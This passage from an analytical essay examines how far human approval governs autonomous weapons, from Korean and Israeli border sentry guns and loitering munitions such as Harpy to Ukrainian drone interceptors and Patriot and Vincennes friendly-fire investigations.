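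Samsung's clearest denial came in 2010, when a company spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots had automatic surveillance but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Human Rights Watch campaigns against autonomous weapons and had reason to stress the danger, but it too wrote, in a photo caption, that the gun could fire if a human granted the command. It called the gun "a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon". SIPRI likewise reported that the SGR-A1 could only alert an operator, who then took control, and that each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

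Velez-Green argues that neither Samsung nor the South Korean government could have admitted to an autonomous function because of the bad press about killer robots on the border. That is a good reason to discount their denials, but not evidence that they were false. It remains uncertain whether the hardware could fire automatically. The computer could already find and follow a person, and a remotely fired gun needs a trigger that responds to a signal, so automatic fire may have required little more than different software. But if Samsung's key physically broke the firing circuit, software alone could not have fired the gun.

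The evidence on use is clearer and suggests that people controlled the guns remotely. In July 2010, Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) reported that the army had placed the guns at a guard post on the southern side of the zone for a trial. A *Stars and Stripes* article from the same month, copied onto a forum by a user called Summer Wine (2010), said that people were operating them from a nearby command centre in an experiment due to run until the end of the year. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly operational. By 2017 SIPRI listed the model as retired, after experimental use in Afghanistan and Iraq, and stated that the army had never fielded it inside the DMZ. None of these reports describes a gun firing on a person without an order.

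### Sentry Tech and Super aEgis II

Israel's Sentry Tech has a simpler public record. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes observers in a command centre activating machine guns on towers along the fence. StrategyPage reported in December 2008 that the operator opens an armoured shelter at the top of the tower and brings out the gun. *Robotic Guns* (Schneier, 2007) quotes a press description saying that ground sensors and aircraft supply targeting data, and that operators push a button to fire once somebody has verified and authorised the target.

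TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster that is sharply critical of Sentry Tech, cites Barbara Opall-Rome, a former *Defense News* bureau chief, as reporting that the designers intended the weapon to be an automated closed-loop system that needed no human input. Rafael says that a person in a protected bunker makes the final decision. Both accounts can be true if the army bought a system capable of automatic fire and chose to run it by remote control. SIPRI, however, does not attribute automatic fire to Sentry Tech and describes it, like the SGR-A1, as able only to raise an alert.

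There is little doubt that the Super aEgis II can engage targets without an operator. SIPRI reports that DoDAAM originally designed the gun to carry out every step by itself, including a spoken warning. Prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DoDAAM then offered three modes. In the first, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and gives the command to shoot. In the second, a person supervises the gun and can override it. In the third, it works without live supervision. DoDAAM said that every customer had chosen the first mode.

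SIPRI's notes trace this often-repeated account to a single BBC article of July 2015, and the statement about customers' settings comes from the company. Asian Scientist's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017) confirms part of the story. It says engineers added the password to calm fears of the gun engaging on its own without warning, though it credits the engineers rather than the buyers. The story is still plausible, because it would be odd for a company to invent customers who distrusted its product, and DoDAAM had advertised automatic fire before. Army Guide's *Super aEgis I Robot* lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing" among the features of an earlier model.

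The buyers reportedly objected that the weapon could make mistakes. This does not show that they thought a machine should never decide to shoot a person. Better sensors might have satisfied them, and DoDAAM was reportedly already working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform.

### Less need for speed

The operator of a border gun usually has more time to respond than the operator of a ship's gun. DoDAAM lists the Super aEgis II's daytime detection range as 3 km. A person running at 5 metres per second needs ten minutes to cover that distance, whereas the subsonic missile in the earlier calculation reached the ship 84 seconds after clearing the horizon. The SGR-A1 detects people at about 1,600 metres at night, which still leaves more than five minutes before a runner arrives. Hills and vegetation will shorten these times, but an operator can often look at the video, speak to the intruder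 and call a superior.

Velez-Green gives two cases in which the operator's approval might take too long. A sniper may fire and disappear while the operator is still deciding, and attackers may come in waves or at several points at once. The second problem is worse if one operator watches several guns. If 20 people ran towards the line at night, an operator who checked each in turn would have 16 seconds per person. But an operator who recognised a mass assault could make one decision about the whole group.

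An exchange of fire on 3 May 2020 shows how slowly a real border engagement can unfold. Yang reports in *Remote K-6 Did Not Operate During GP Response Fire* that North Korea fired on a South Korean guard post inside the DMZ at about 7:41 a.m. According to Asia Economy, the post's commander tried to return fire with a remotely fired machine gun from 8:01 to 8:04, but its firing pin had broken. At 8:13 a regimental commander watching by video ordered soldiers to use another gun. They fired their first aimed shot 32 minutes after the first impact.

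The broken firing pin would have stopped the gun from firing in an automatic mode too. The 20 minutes before anyone tried the remote gun are more informative, because they suggest that commanders did not regard an immediate reply as essential. A mistaken shot across that border could also start a larger fight, which is a reason to involve senior officers. StrategyPage (2020) identifies the failed weapon as a Super aEgis II and adds that South Korea had bought most of them for the DMZ. That is hard to reconcile with SIPRI's account of a gun exported to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to guard air bases and infrastructure, and StrategyPage is the weaker source. Whatever the model, soldiers were operating it by remote control. The incident also casts doubt on SIPRI's explanation that the 1953 armistice kept sentry guns out of the zone, since this post had at least two machine guns.

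The companies gave reasons other than speed. Stilwell's *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ* quotes Huh as saying that human soldiers fall asleep or lose concentration. DoDAAM's vice-president, Park Sung-ho, told Reuters in remarks carried by Gizmodo in 2012 that robots could reduce combat losses and the number of soldiers needed. An army can accept these arguments for automating the watch and still require a person to fire the gun. They also count against any general rule that fast attacks drive automation, because DoDAAM designed a fully automatic gun for targets that move at walking or running pace.

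### Turrets since 2022

In 2022 the Israeli army put a newer kind of turret above the Al Arub refugee camp in the West Bank and in the city of Hebron. The Los Angeles Times article *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) reports that the turrets fired tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and that the army described the deployment as a test. The manufacturer, Smart Shooter, said a person always chose the target and the ammunition. A soldier can lock the turret onto one person in a crowd, or onto one part of the body, and the system fires only after its software has assessed wind, distance and speed.

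The soldier is therefore in the loop, and the program controls only the timing and aim of the shot. Residents said the turrets fired without warning and faster than soldiers did, but that complaint is about how soldiers use the turrets and isn't evidence of automatic fire. A more important difference from the DMZ is that civilians live within range of these guns, so no army could reasonably presume that everyone in range is hostile. Human approval also does not make the weapon harmless. The Israeli rights group B'Tselem warned that sponge bullets can kill.

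More recent turrets are mainly for shooting down drones. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*, reported in July that the Marine Corps had chosen the Bullfrog, made by Allen Control Systems, for its air defences. The weapon combines cameras, software and a standard machine gun. According to TechSpot, it finds and tracks a target by itself, then presents it to an operator for approval, and it also appears able to target people on the ground. The company says an operator must give the command to fire. That approval step would make the Bullfrog semi-autonomous in American terms, although the press calls it autonomous.

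The Bullfrog is also less tied to one place. Roaten explains in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* that the Marines' system is based on a light vehicle, so its surroundings can change from day to day. Ukraine has its own anti-drone turret, Sky Sentinel, which has succeeded in battle according to CUAS Hub's *ACS wins US contract for AI weapon system*. It is unconfirmed whether Sky Sentinel fires automatically. If it does, it would still be closer to a small Phalanx than to a border sentry, because its targets have nobody aboard.

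### A limit or a setting

The table separates capability, the maker's position and reported use for the five turrets that can target people.

| Weapon | Evidence that it can fire without approval | Maker's position | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | Disputed | A person must fire | Remote control, in trials |
| Sentry Tech | One journalist's account of the design | A person decides | Remote control |
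| Super aEgis II | Strong: the maker offers the mode | The customer chooses | Human approval, according to the maker |
| Smart Shooter turret | None in the reports | A person selects the target | Remote control |
| Bullfrog | Suggestive: software does everything up to approval | An operator must order fire | Prototype contract |

The last two columns support the view that people accepted automatic fire from ship guns only as long as the targets were not human. Navies describe the automatic mode of their close-in guns in training texts and official articles, while the makers of sentry guns deny having such a mode or stress that nobody uses it. Even a false denial would suggest that the maker expected people to condemn the feature. By 2010, three decades of automatic fire at missiles had evidently not made automatic fire at people respectable.

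The Super aEgis II shows that that limit may be easy to abandon. Its customers keep a person in the loop by choosing one of three settings, and a guard with several minutes to decide loses hardly anything by waiting for an order. Nobody knows whether customers would keep the setting during a mass attack, or with one operator responsible for dozens of guns. States have also used weapons that kill people without a human decision, such as landmines and the self-firing devices on the old East German border.

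Some writers would welcome a switch to automatic fire. SIPRI records a legal argument that unsupervised fire could be lawful where civilians are unlikely to be present and the circumstances make force proportionate. It also records the opposing argument that a gun unable to recognise civilians or judge proportionality can never lawfully fire by itself. Velez-Green argues that a supervised automatic SGR-A1 would make war less likely, because North Korea would expect an attack to fail. But automatic fire could deter North Korea only if North Korea believed the gun was capable of it, and Samsung was publicly denying that it was. Velez-Green also concedes that a supervisor would probably be too late to save the first people shot by mistake, and could only switch the gun off before it shot more.

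Velez-Green proposes that defensive robots stay in one place and have a short range, to reassure neighbours. A neighbouring army can watch the gun to check that it stays in place, and can estimate its range from its calibre. But the army cannot see which of the three modes a Super aEgis II is in, and the owner could presumably change the mode overnight without touching the gun.

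## Loitering munitions and drone interceptors

The border guns stayed in one place, as ship guns in effect do, but targeted people. Unlike the border guns, Israel's Harpy targets only equipment, but it flies far from its launcher to find it. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and early 1990s to destroy air defence radars, and some writers call it the first loitering munition.

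### How Harpy finds a radar

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how a Harpy attack proceeds. Before launch, a crew chooses an area and loads a flight route or GPS coordinates, along with a library of frequency bands. Harpy flies to the area, circles, and compares the radar signals it detects with the library. When a signal matches, Harpy homes in on it and dives, with no operator directly supervising. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy breaks off the attack and resumes circling. IAI advertises an endurance of nine hours.

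The crew decides to destroy any enemy radar in that area during those hours, and the weapon selects the specific radar, so Harpy is an autonomous weapon system when used this way. IAI calls Harpy fully autonomous (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but it is unclear whether any armed force has used it this way in combat. In the early 2000s, IAI developed a datalink that lets an operator designate the target remotely, so Harpy's classification, like that of the Phalanx, depends on how a crew uses it.

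Harpy's designers left the choice of target to the machine because air defence crews move their radars, so an attacker may know only roughly where a radar is. The datalink was added late, which suggests that early operators also had no way to approve a target far beyond the horizon. As with the Super aEgis II, speed was not the reason, since a weapon that can circle for nine hours could often wait for its operator to respond.

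The table compares Harpy with a ship's gun, and with the drone interceptors described below, on the four limits that made defensive weapons acceptable.

| Limit | Ship's close-in gun | Harpy | Drone interceptor in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The ship and the space around it | An area the crew chooses, possibly far away | Airspace near the launch site, which may be at sea |
| Target class | Missiles and aircraft; later also small boats | Radars transmitting on listed frequencies | Attack drones with nobody aboard |
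| Duration | Seconds per engagement, but the mode can stay on for hours | Up to nine hours per flight | One short flight |
| Who moves first | The attacker, judged by course and speed | Often the side that launches Harpy | The attacker, whose drone is already in the air |

Harpy is good at identifying its class of target because few civilian objects transmit like an air defence radar. Its list of frequencies is arguably a better test of identity than Phalanx's three tests of course and speed. But a radar, unlike a missile, often has a crew. Harpy also has no camera to check what is near the radar, and the signal can be the same whether the radar is beside a clinic or in a desert.

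The loss of a fixed location matters more, because the user is no longer on the spot. PAX also counts the user's presence in favour of older defensive systems. A ship's crew can see a friendly helicopter take off, but a crew that launched Harpy hours ago may not know who has since moved into the area.

Harpy also reverses the last limit, since an attacker would want to destroy radars before sending in aircraft. A force could use Harpy to defend itself, but the weapon's criteria don't require the other side to have attacked.

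### First wave and second wave

According to a 2021 study by Bode and Watts, the lawyers Farrant and Ford called close-in guns "first-wave" autonomous weapons and Harpy a "second-wave" one. The labels correctly place the guns before Harpy and reflect a real similarity, since both weapons compare a sensor reading with stored criteria and attack without a further order.

Harpy's later date and its resemblance to Phalanx do not show that its design came from Phalanx. Phalanx tracks its target with its own radar, while Harpy passively detects the target's radar emissions. IAI describes Harpy as combining the capabilities of an uncrewed aircraft and a missile, which suggests a different origin, and SIPRI surveyed air defence systems and loitering weapons as separate classes.

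Weapons that find their own targets are also older than either, and some were developed without the example of a gun defending a ship. CNAS traces American weapons with autonomous functions back to a homing torpedo of the Second World War. A separate line of development led to Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile whose radar can search for vehicles that match set criteria. According to UST Media, its designers were preparing for massed Soviet tanks on the North German Plain.

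The clearest connection between the two waves is that their weapons were built for opposite sides of the same contest. Israel wanted Harpy because air defences were improving. Automated defence can therefore lead to automated attack even if nobody treats the first as a moral or legal precedent for the second. Officials who accepted Harpy might still have reasoned that navies already let guns choose their targets, but showing this would require a procurement file or a legal review. The wave labels are a later classification, so they are not evidence of how officials reasoned at the time.

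### What 24 loitering munitions show about approval

If Harpy had set the standard for loitering munitions, most later models should attack without human approval. Bode and Watts tested something close to this in 2023 with a catalogue of 24 models from ten countries. At least 16 states had acquired models in the catalogue. Like their air defence catalogue, it is not a random sample. They selected weapons from established producers (eight are Israeli and four American), from newer ones such as Turkey, and from recent wars, and included projects that never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow.

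| Feature | Models out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automated navigation | 24 |
| Advertised for use in populated, urban areas | 18 |
| Can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people | 14 |
| Described as having target or object recognition software | At least 8 |
| May use AI in targeting | 2 |

Most of the 24 are advertised as having a human in the loop, and a majority also let the operator call off an attack, for example if a civilian walks into view. IAI gave operators more control in Harpy's successor, the Harop, which it unveiled in 2009. The Harop carries a camera and sends video to an operator, who can set the area, redirect the aircraft, inspect the target before approving the attack, and abort the dive. Bode and Watts conclude that direct human control over targeting is "a widely accepted principle" for loitering munitions.

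This fits poorly with the idea that autonomy spread from earlier weapons to later ones. Harpy chose its own targets, but its successors returned that choice to a person once cameras and datalinks made that practical. The later models also attacked targets that are harder to judge. A radar is military by nature, while a person's status can change in a moment, as when a soldier surrenders. If acceptance of Harpy had depended on its narrow target class, one would expect later weapons to keep human approval for such targets.

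Bode and Watts are less reassured and argue that approval can become nominal, because a soldier using a backpack-sized weapon near the front is under stress, may be overloaded and may fall into automation bias. The anti-tank and anti-personnel models have ranges of up to 50 km, so an attack could fall anywhere in a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres around the launch point, compared with about eight square kilometres for the area within a mile of a ship. An operator can choose a much smaller search area. Bode and Watts want rules that limit both area and flight time.

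They also say that the munitions they examined appear to have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets without further intervention. The catalogue only partly supports this. At least eight models, a third of the sample, reportedly have recognition software, but software that recognises a tank does not necessarily let the weapon attack it unprompted. Michael Horowitz, a military technology specialist whom they quote, points out that when companies advertise autonomy in their brochures, they often mean correcting the flight path towards a target that a person has identified.

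Like the earlier catalogue, this one also relies on makers' claims, and companies that exaggerate autonomy to buyers may play it down at the United Nations. Combat reports are often no better at showing how soldiers use the weapons. In March 2021, a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions might have attacked militias in Libya without immediate human supervision. The head of STM, the manufacturer, replied that its autonomous technology was mostly for navigation. Wreckage alone would not show whether a person or a program chose the target, because the damage looks the same either way.

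*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites accounts of Ukrainian loitering munitions that use force without human approval in the final stage of flight. This could mean that an operator selects a tank and the munition finishes the attack after jamming cuts the video link, or that the munition arrives and picks a tank by itself. The machine chooses the target only in the second case. In both cases, jamming is a more likely motive than speed, because an operator with a working link could usually steer the munition to the end.

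### Interceptors against mass drone attack

Since 2022 Russia has attacked Ukraine with large numbers of Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that mostly fly to preset coordinates and explode there. Ukraine's defences include interceptor drones, small, fast aircraft that destroy a Shahed by hitting it or exploding close by. The main argument for them is cost. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026) reports that a Shahed costs up to $50,000 and a P1-SUN, an interceptor made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, about $3,000. It also quotes an adviser, Hvozdiar, who said that Russia launched more than 6,000 missiles and drones in January alone and that no country could make enough missiles to stop them all.

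People flew most of the early interceptions, and Ukraine met a mass attack largely by training more pilots and buying them cheap aircraft. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) reports, citing *The Economist*, that Ukraine destroyed 1,704 Shaheds in January and that interceptors accounted for 70% of them, roughly 1,200. It describes a neurologist and a graphic designer learning to fly interceptors at a range north of Kyiv. The leading model at the time, the Sting, cost $2,000 to $2,500 and was outperforming more expensive semi-autonomous rivals.

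SkyFall has since added AI guidance to the P1-SUN. At a demonstration in June 2026, a pilot flew the first part of the interception. The software detected a replica Shahed, marked it with a green square on the pilot's screen, and steered the drone to it after the pilot let go of the controls (DroneXL, 2026). SkyFall says it trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions (The Public, *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat 'Shaheds'*). The company also claims the system can lock on from up to a kilometre away, depending on the camera (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine unveils AI-powered P1-SUN Long drone*, 2026).

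The demonstration is good evidence that the guidance works against a cooperative target in daylight or similar conditions, but weaker evidence of how it performs in combat. SkyFall counts only dozens of AI-assisted strikes since the previous November, among thousands of interceptions. Even 90 AI-assisted strikes out of 3,000 interceptions would be 3%.

A rough calculation shows why designers automated the last stretch first. If an interceptor flies at 300 km/h and a propeller-driven Shahed at 180 km/h, the interceptor closes the final kilometre in 30 seconds from behind, or 7.5 seconds head-on. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* gives a speed of 500 to 600 km/h for the newer jet-powered Geran-4. At 550 km/h, the head-on time would fall to about four seconds, and the interceptor could never catch the drone from behind. Steering by video becomes very hard at such speeds, but operators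 still have time to choose the target, because even the jet needs 11 minutes to cross 100 km and radar operators can often follow it for much of that time.

*Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system that Ukraine tested in combat in the Kharkiv region. The operator selects a target and orders the attack, and the interceptor then flies to the Shahed, recognises it and destroys it. The ministry says that this automates 95% of the interception cycle. The remaining 5% includes the decision that matters most for human control, so the figure is a better measure of labour saved than of authority delegated. Under the American definition, the weapon is semi-autonomous as long as it attacks the drone that the operator picked. But if two aircraft are close together when the camera takes over, the recognition software may in effect determine which one is hit.

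Other models also automate the end of the flight. The Octopus, a British and Ukrainian design, uses image recognition to guide itself in the final phase, which RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* says makes a hit significantly more likely. H I Sutton's *Ukrainian Interceptor Drones* says Odin's Win_Hit also has an autonomous final phase. Accounts of the Sting differ. UNITED24 Media's *The Cheap Ukrainian Interceptor Drones the World Is Racing to Get* (2026), a promotional article, says it has "AI-assisted targeting", which could mean anything from marking a target on the screen to flying into it.

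| Interceptor | Automatic steps | Steps left to a person | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1-SUN with AI guidance | Detecting and marking the target; final approach | Flying the first phase; handing over control | Public demonstration; combat use claimed by the maker |
| Unnamed system, Kharkiv region | Launch, flight, recognition and final approach | Choosing the target; ordering the attack | Ministry statement about a combat trial |
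| Octopus | Final approach | Not specified for the earlier steps | RUSI's analysis |
| Win_Hit | Final phase | Not specified for the earlier steps | H I Sutton's guide |
| Sting | Some assistance with targeting, by one account | Piloting | Press reports and the maker's statements |

The American interceptors Coyote and Roadrunner raise the same question of who selects the target. Raytheon's Coyote is an expendable drone, while Anduril designed Roadrunner to return and land if it has not attacked. An operator can launch a recoverable interceptor at a doubtful radar track and decide whether to attack while it is in flight, which a gun does not allow. This makes it easier to keep human approval, but a force may still choose not to. The command software could treat the launch order as permission to attack or require a second approval before impact, and the interceptor would look the same in flight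 either way.

As with missile salvos at sea, the number of incoming drones may eventually push people out of the decision to engage. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes mass drone attack as a problem of arithmetic. The one-click system helps because the operator no longer has to fly the interceptor, but each target still needs its own click. The next step would be to let the operator approve a whole group of targets, or let the software pick Shaheds in a given area. Particle News' *Ukraine demonstrates AI-assisted interceptor drones as officials signal move toward full autonomy*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, cites a Ukrainian official as saying that fully autonomous navigation and final attack will become more common by the end of 2026. "Final attack" may again mean only the last stretch towards a target that a person has chosen.

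Interceptors that chose their own Shahed targets would resemble a Phalanx in automatic mode more than a Harpy, because they would attack uncrewed machines in response to an attack already under way. They are already less confined to fixed sites than a Phalanx, though. Ukrainian military intelligence has put Sting interceptors on its Magura sea drones, and Janes cites a statement by the Sting's maker, Wild Hornets, that one launched from a sea drone had shot down a Shahed for the first time. A human pilot was flying that Sting, so it was not operating autonomously.

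Exports could change the surroundings more sharply. Ukraine has closed its airspace to airliners, so almost everything flying over the country is military. President Zelenskyy has offered to stop Shaheds in the Emirates and Europe, where many civilian aircraft fly. The same software that rarely makes a harmful mistake over Kharkiv could make one near Dubai.

### From intercepting drones to attacking people

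Automatic engagement could spread from interceptors to attack weapons only if something carried over, such as guidance software, a military unit's way of working or a legal argument. Software is the most plausible route, because a program that keeps a moving object in the centre of a camera image can follow a truck as well as a drone. Recognition transfers less easily, since a program trained on SkyFall's videos to recognise a Shahed in the air would need different data to recognise a soldier among trees.

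The dates, however, suggest attack weapons had this kind of guidance first. By 2017 Poland's WB Group was advertising an automatic attack mode for its Warmate loitering munition, which used video tracking to hit a target an operator had selected. The American Switchblade could also follow a moving target once someone had designated it. SkyFall's AI-assisted interceptions began only in late 2025. If engineers borrowed guidance methods, they could have adapted them from attack weapons for defence.

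Hardware and units have also moved from attack to defence. Bode and Watts refer to Coyote in their discussion of loitering munitions, citing a 2017 article that called it a "multi-mission" drone, and Raytheon later adapted it as an interceptor. Ukraine built the Magura boats to attack ships and later put Sting interceptors on them. Neither example shows that permission to fire without approval moved from defence to attack. It also remains unproven that any force has taken an interceptor's targeting software, or the rules for using it, and applied them to attacks on vehicles or people.

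Automatic fire at a Shahed is comparatively easy to defend legally because the target is a weapon in flight with nobody aboard. Automatic fire at a parked truck would be harder to defend, because a lawyer would have to explain how the software distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones. Software that targeted soldiers would also have to recognise when they were wounded or surrendering, which it could not learn from 10,000 videos of Shaheds.

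## Accident investigations

After an accident, an armed force usually has to explain what the crew saw, how long they had and who gave the order, which brochures and combat announcements leave out. In an interview for *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Bode said that failures of air defence systems often made people more willing to talk and led to more reports on how the systems operate.

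Some of the fullest records concern the US Army's Patriot system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew, and an American fighter attacked a Patriot radar.

### The Tornado

A Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at almost 18,000 feet as the aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Accounts differ on the date because it happened at 23:48 Greenwich time on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait.

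The battery's computer had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, so the crew believed it was heading for their radar. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, explains that the computer classed tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an "identification, friend or foe" query. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

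The Tornado did not answer the query. Ground crew had checked its identification equipment before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the missile battery had not loaded it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure would also have prevented the Tornado from replying with that code.

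The crew had about one minute to decide. A symbol on their screen showed a missile coming straight at them, the query brought no reply, and they fired. The query was a poor check on the computer's classification, which was already based partly on the missing reply. Another unit might have told them that friendly aircraft were returning, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

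If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they could not have known that waiting was safe. If the track had been a real missile and they had delayed, it could have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed them. American investigators concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

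The British summary lists "autonomous" operation among those causes, meaning only that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) called this "autonomous mode", which is easy to confuse with automatic fire. Hawley describes Patriot's two firing modes as semi-automatic, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and automatic, in which the operator can only veto engagements.

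The battery's operating mode is less clear. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests they chose to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic", and Hawley attributes both shootdowns to reliance on automatic mode. If the crew did approve the shot, a person was in the loop but had little information beyond the computer's classification.

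### The order to make launchers ready

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. No missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready status. On 2 April, with this arrangement in place, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker homed in on the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the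 launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

Keeping the launchers on standby was supposed to require a person to approve each engagement instead of only being able to stop it, but the same order was used to prepare the launchers and to let them fire. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. In semi-automatic mode, that order would have readied the launchers, but an operator would still have had to authorise a shot. The choice of mode therefore mattered more here than it may have in the Tornado shootdown, where the battery crew apparently wanted to fire.

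An army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and showed obvious hindsight bias, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the army had trained them to do.

The third incident, between the two shootdowns, involved an F-16. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked the fighter, and the pilot bombed a radar in response. The pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site. The Patriot did not fire, so the mistaken attack in this case was the pilot's decision.

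### Two of 11 engagements

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, and Patriot engaged all nine. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Patriot also hit two friendly aircraft, which account for 18% of the combined 11 engagements. Hawley calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", but the crew that fired at the Tornado thought it was an anti-radiation missile.

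With so few engagements, one more mistake would have raised the share to 25%. The share also depends heavily on how many enemy missiles there were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500. If *p* is the chance of a mistaken engagement per friendly sortie, *N* the number of sorties and *E* the number of enemy missiles engaged, the share of engagements that are mistaken is

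*pN* / (*pN* + *E*)

With nine enemy missiles and 41,000 sorties, keeping mistakes to 1% of Patriot's engagements would have required about one mistake per 450,000 sorties, roughly 1/22 of the actual rate. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements.

The 18% figure therefore describes that war fairly but is a poor estimate of how often Patriot makes errors elsewhere. The calculation also helps explain when automatic mode makes sense. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a month in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one.

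### How automatic mode became routine

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system, deployed briefly in the 1970s, for defending against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was built to intercept missiles at the edge of space, in a war where commanders would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly.

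Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the army fielded it in 1984. The early studies supported the view that Patriot's firing logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but kept the mode because Safeguard's logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

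The army's attitude to automatic mode changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles. In Hawley's account, the army then congratulated itself, became complacent and began to rely on automatic mode. It also reduced crews' experience and training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this and urged the people who designed the system and its training to be cautious, but "got nowhere". After the 2003 losses, a senior technical specialist on the army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

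This source supports the second step of the claim, that repeated use made delegation acceptable, more directly than most. The army first discouraged automatic fire, then used it because of an urgent threat, and then treated it as normal. The history fits the first step less well. Fast missiles gave crews a reason to switch on the automatic mode, but designers had included it partly because it already existed.

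Hawley also tells the story as someone whose warnings the army ignored, so other participants might describe the 1990s differently. The account concerns one army's trust in one weapon, and it does not show that anyone applied the same trust to loitering munitions or other newer weapons.

### Airliners and human decisions

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, but its captain decided to fire. Crew members had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. Aegis recordings later showed that it was climbing. Bode and Watts wrongly describe the airliner as descending in one passage.

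The crew's fear stemmed from an attack 14 months before they fired at the wrong aircraft. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's Phalanx was in standby when the missiles arrived, and the ship did not fire back. The navy then loosened its rules of engagement so that captains could act on signs of hostile intent without waiting for an attack.

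The shootdown of Flight 655 suggests that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard. The Aegis computer had the correct altitude, and a program that fired only on descending aircraft would not have fired on the airliner. But the crew relied on a display that gave altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, uses the shootdown as one of its main cases.

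An Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. The firing mode is unknown. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. A commander said afterwards that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach a superior and had ten seconds to decide. The ten-second figure comes from the force that fired, which had a reason to stress how little time its operator had.

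Bode also writes that operators sometimes get as little as ten seconds. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. That error would have been especially hard to find in ten seconds, and somebody needed to catch it before the airliner took off. Officials also left the airspace open that night, when they could have closed it.

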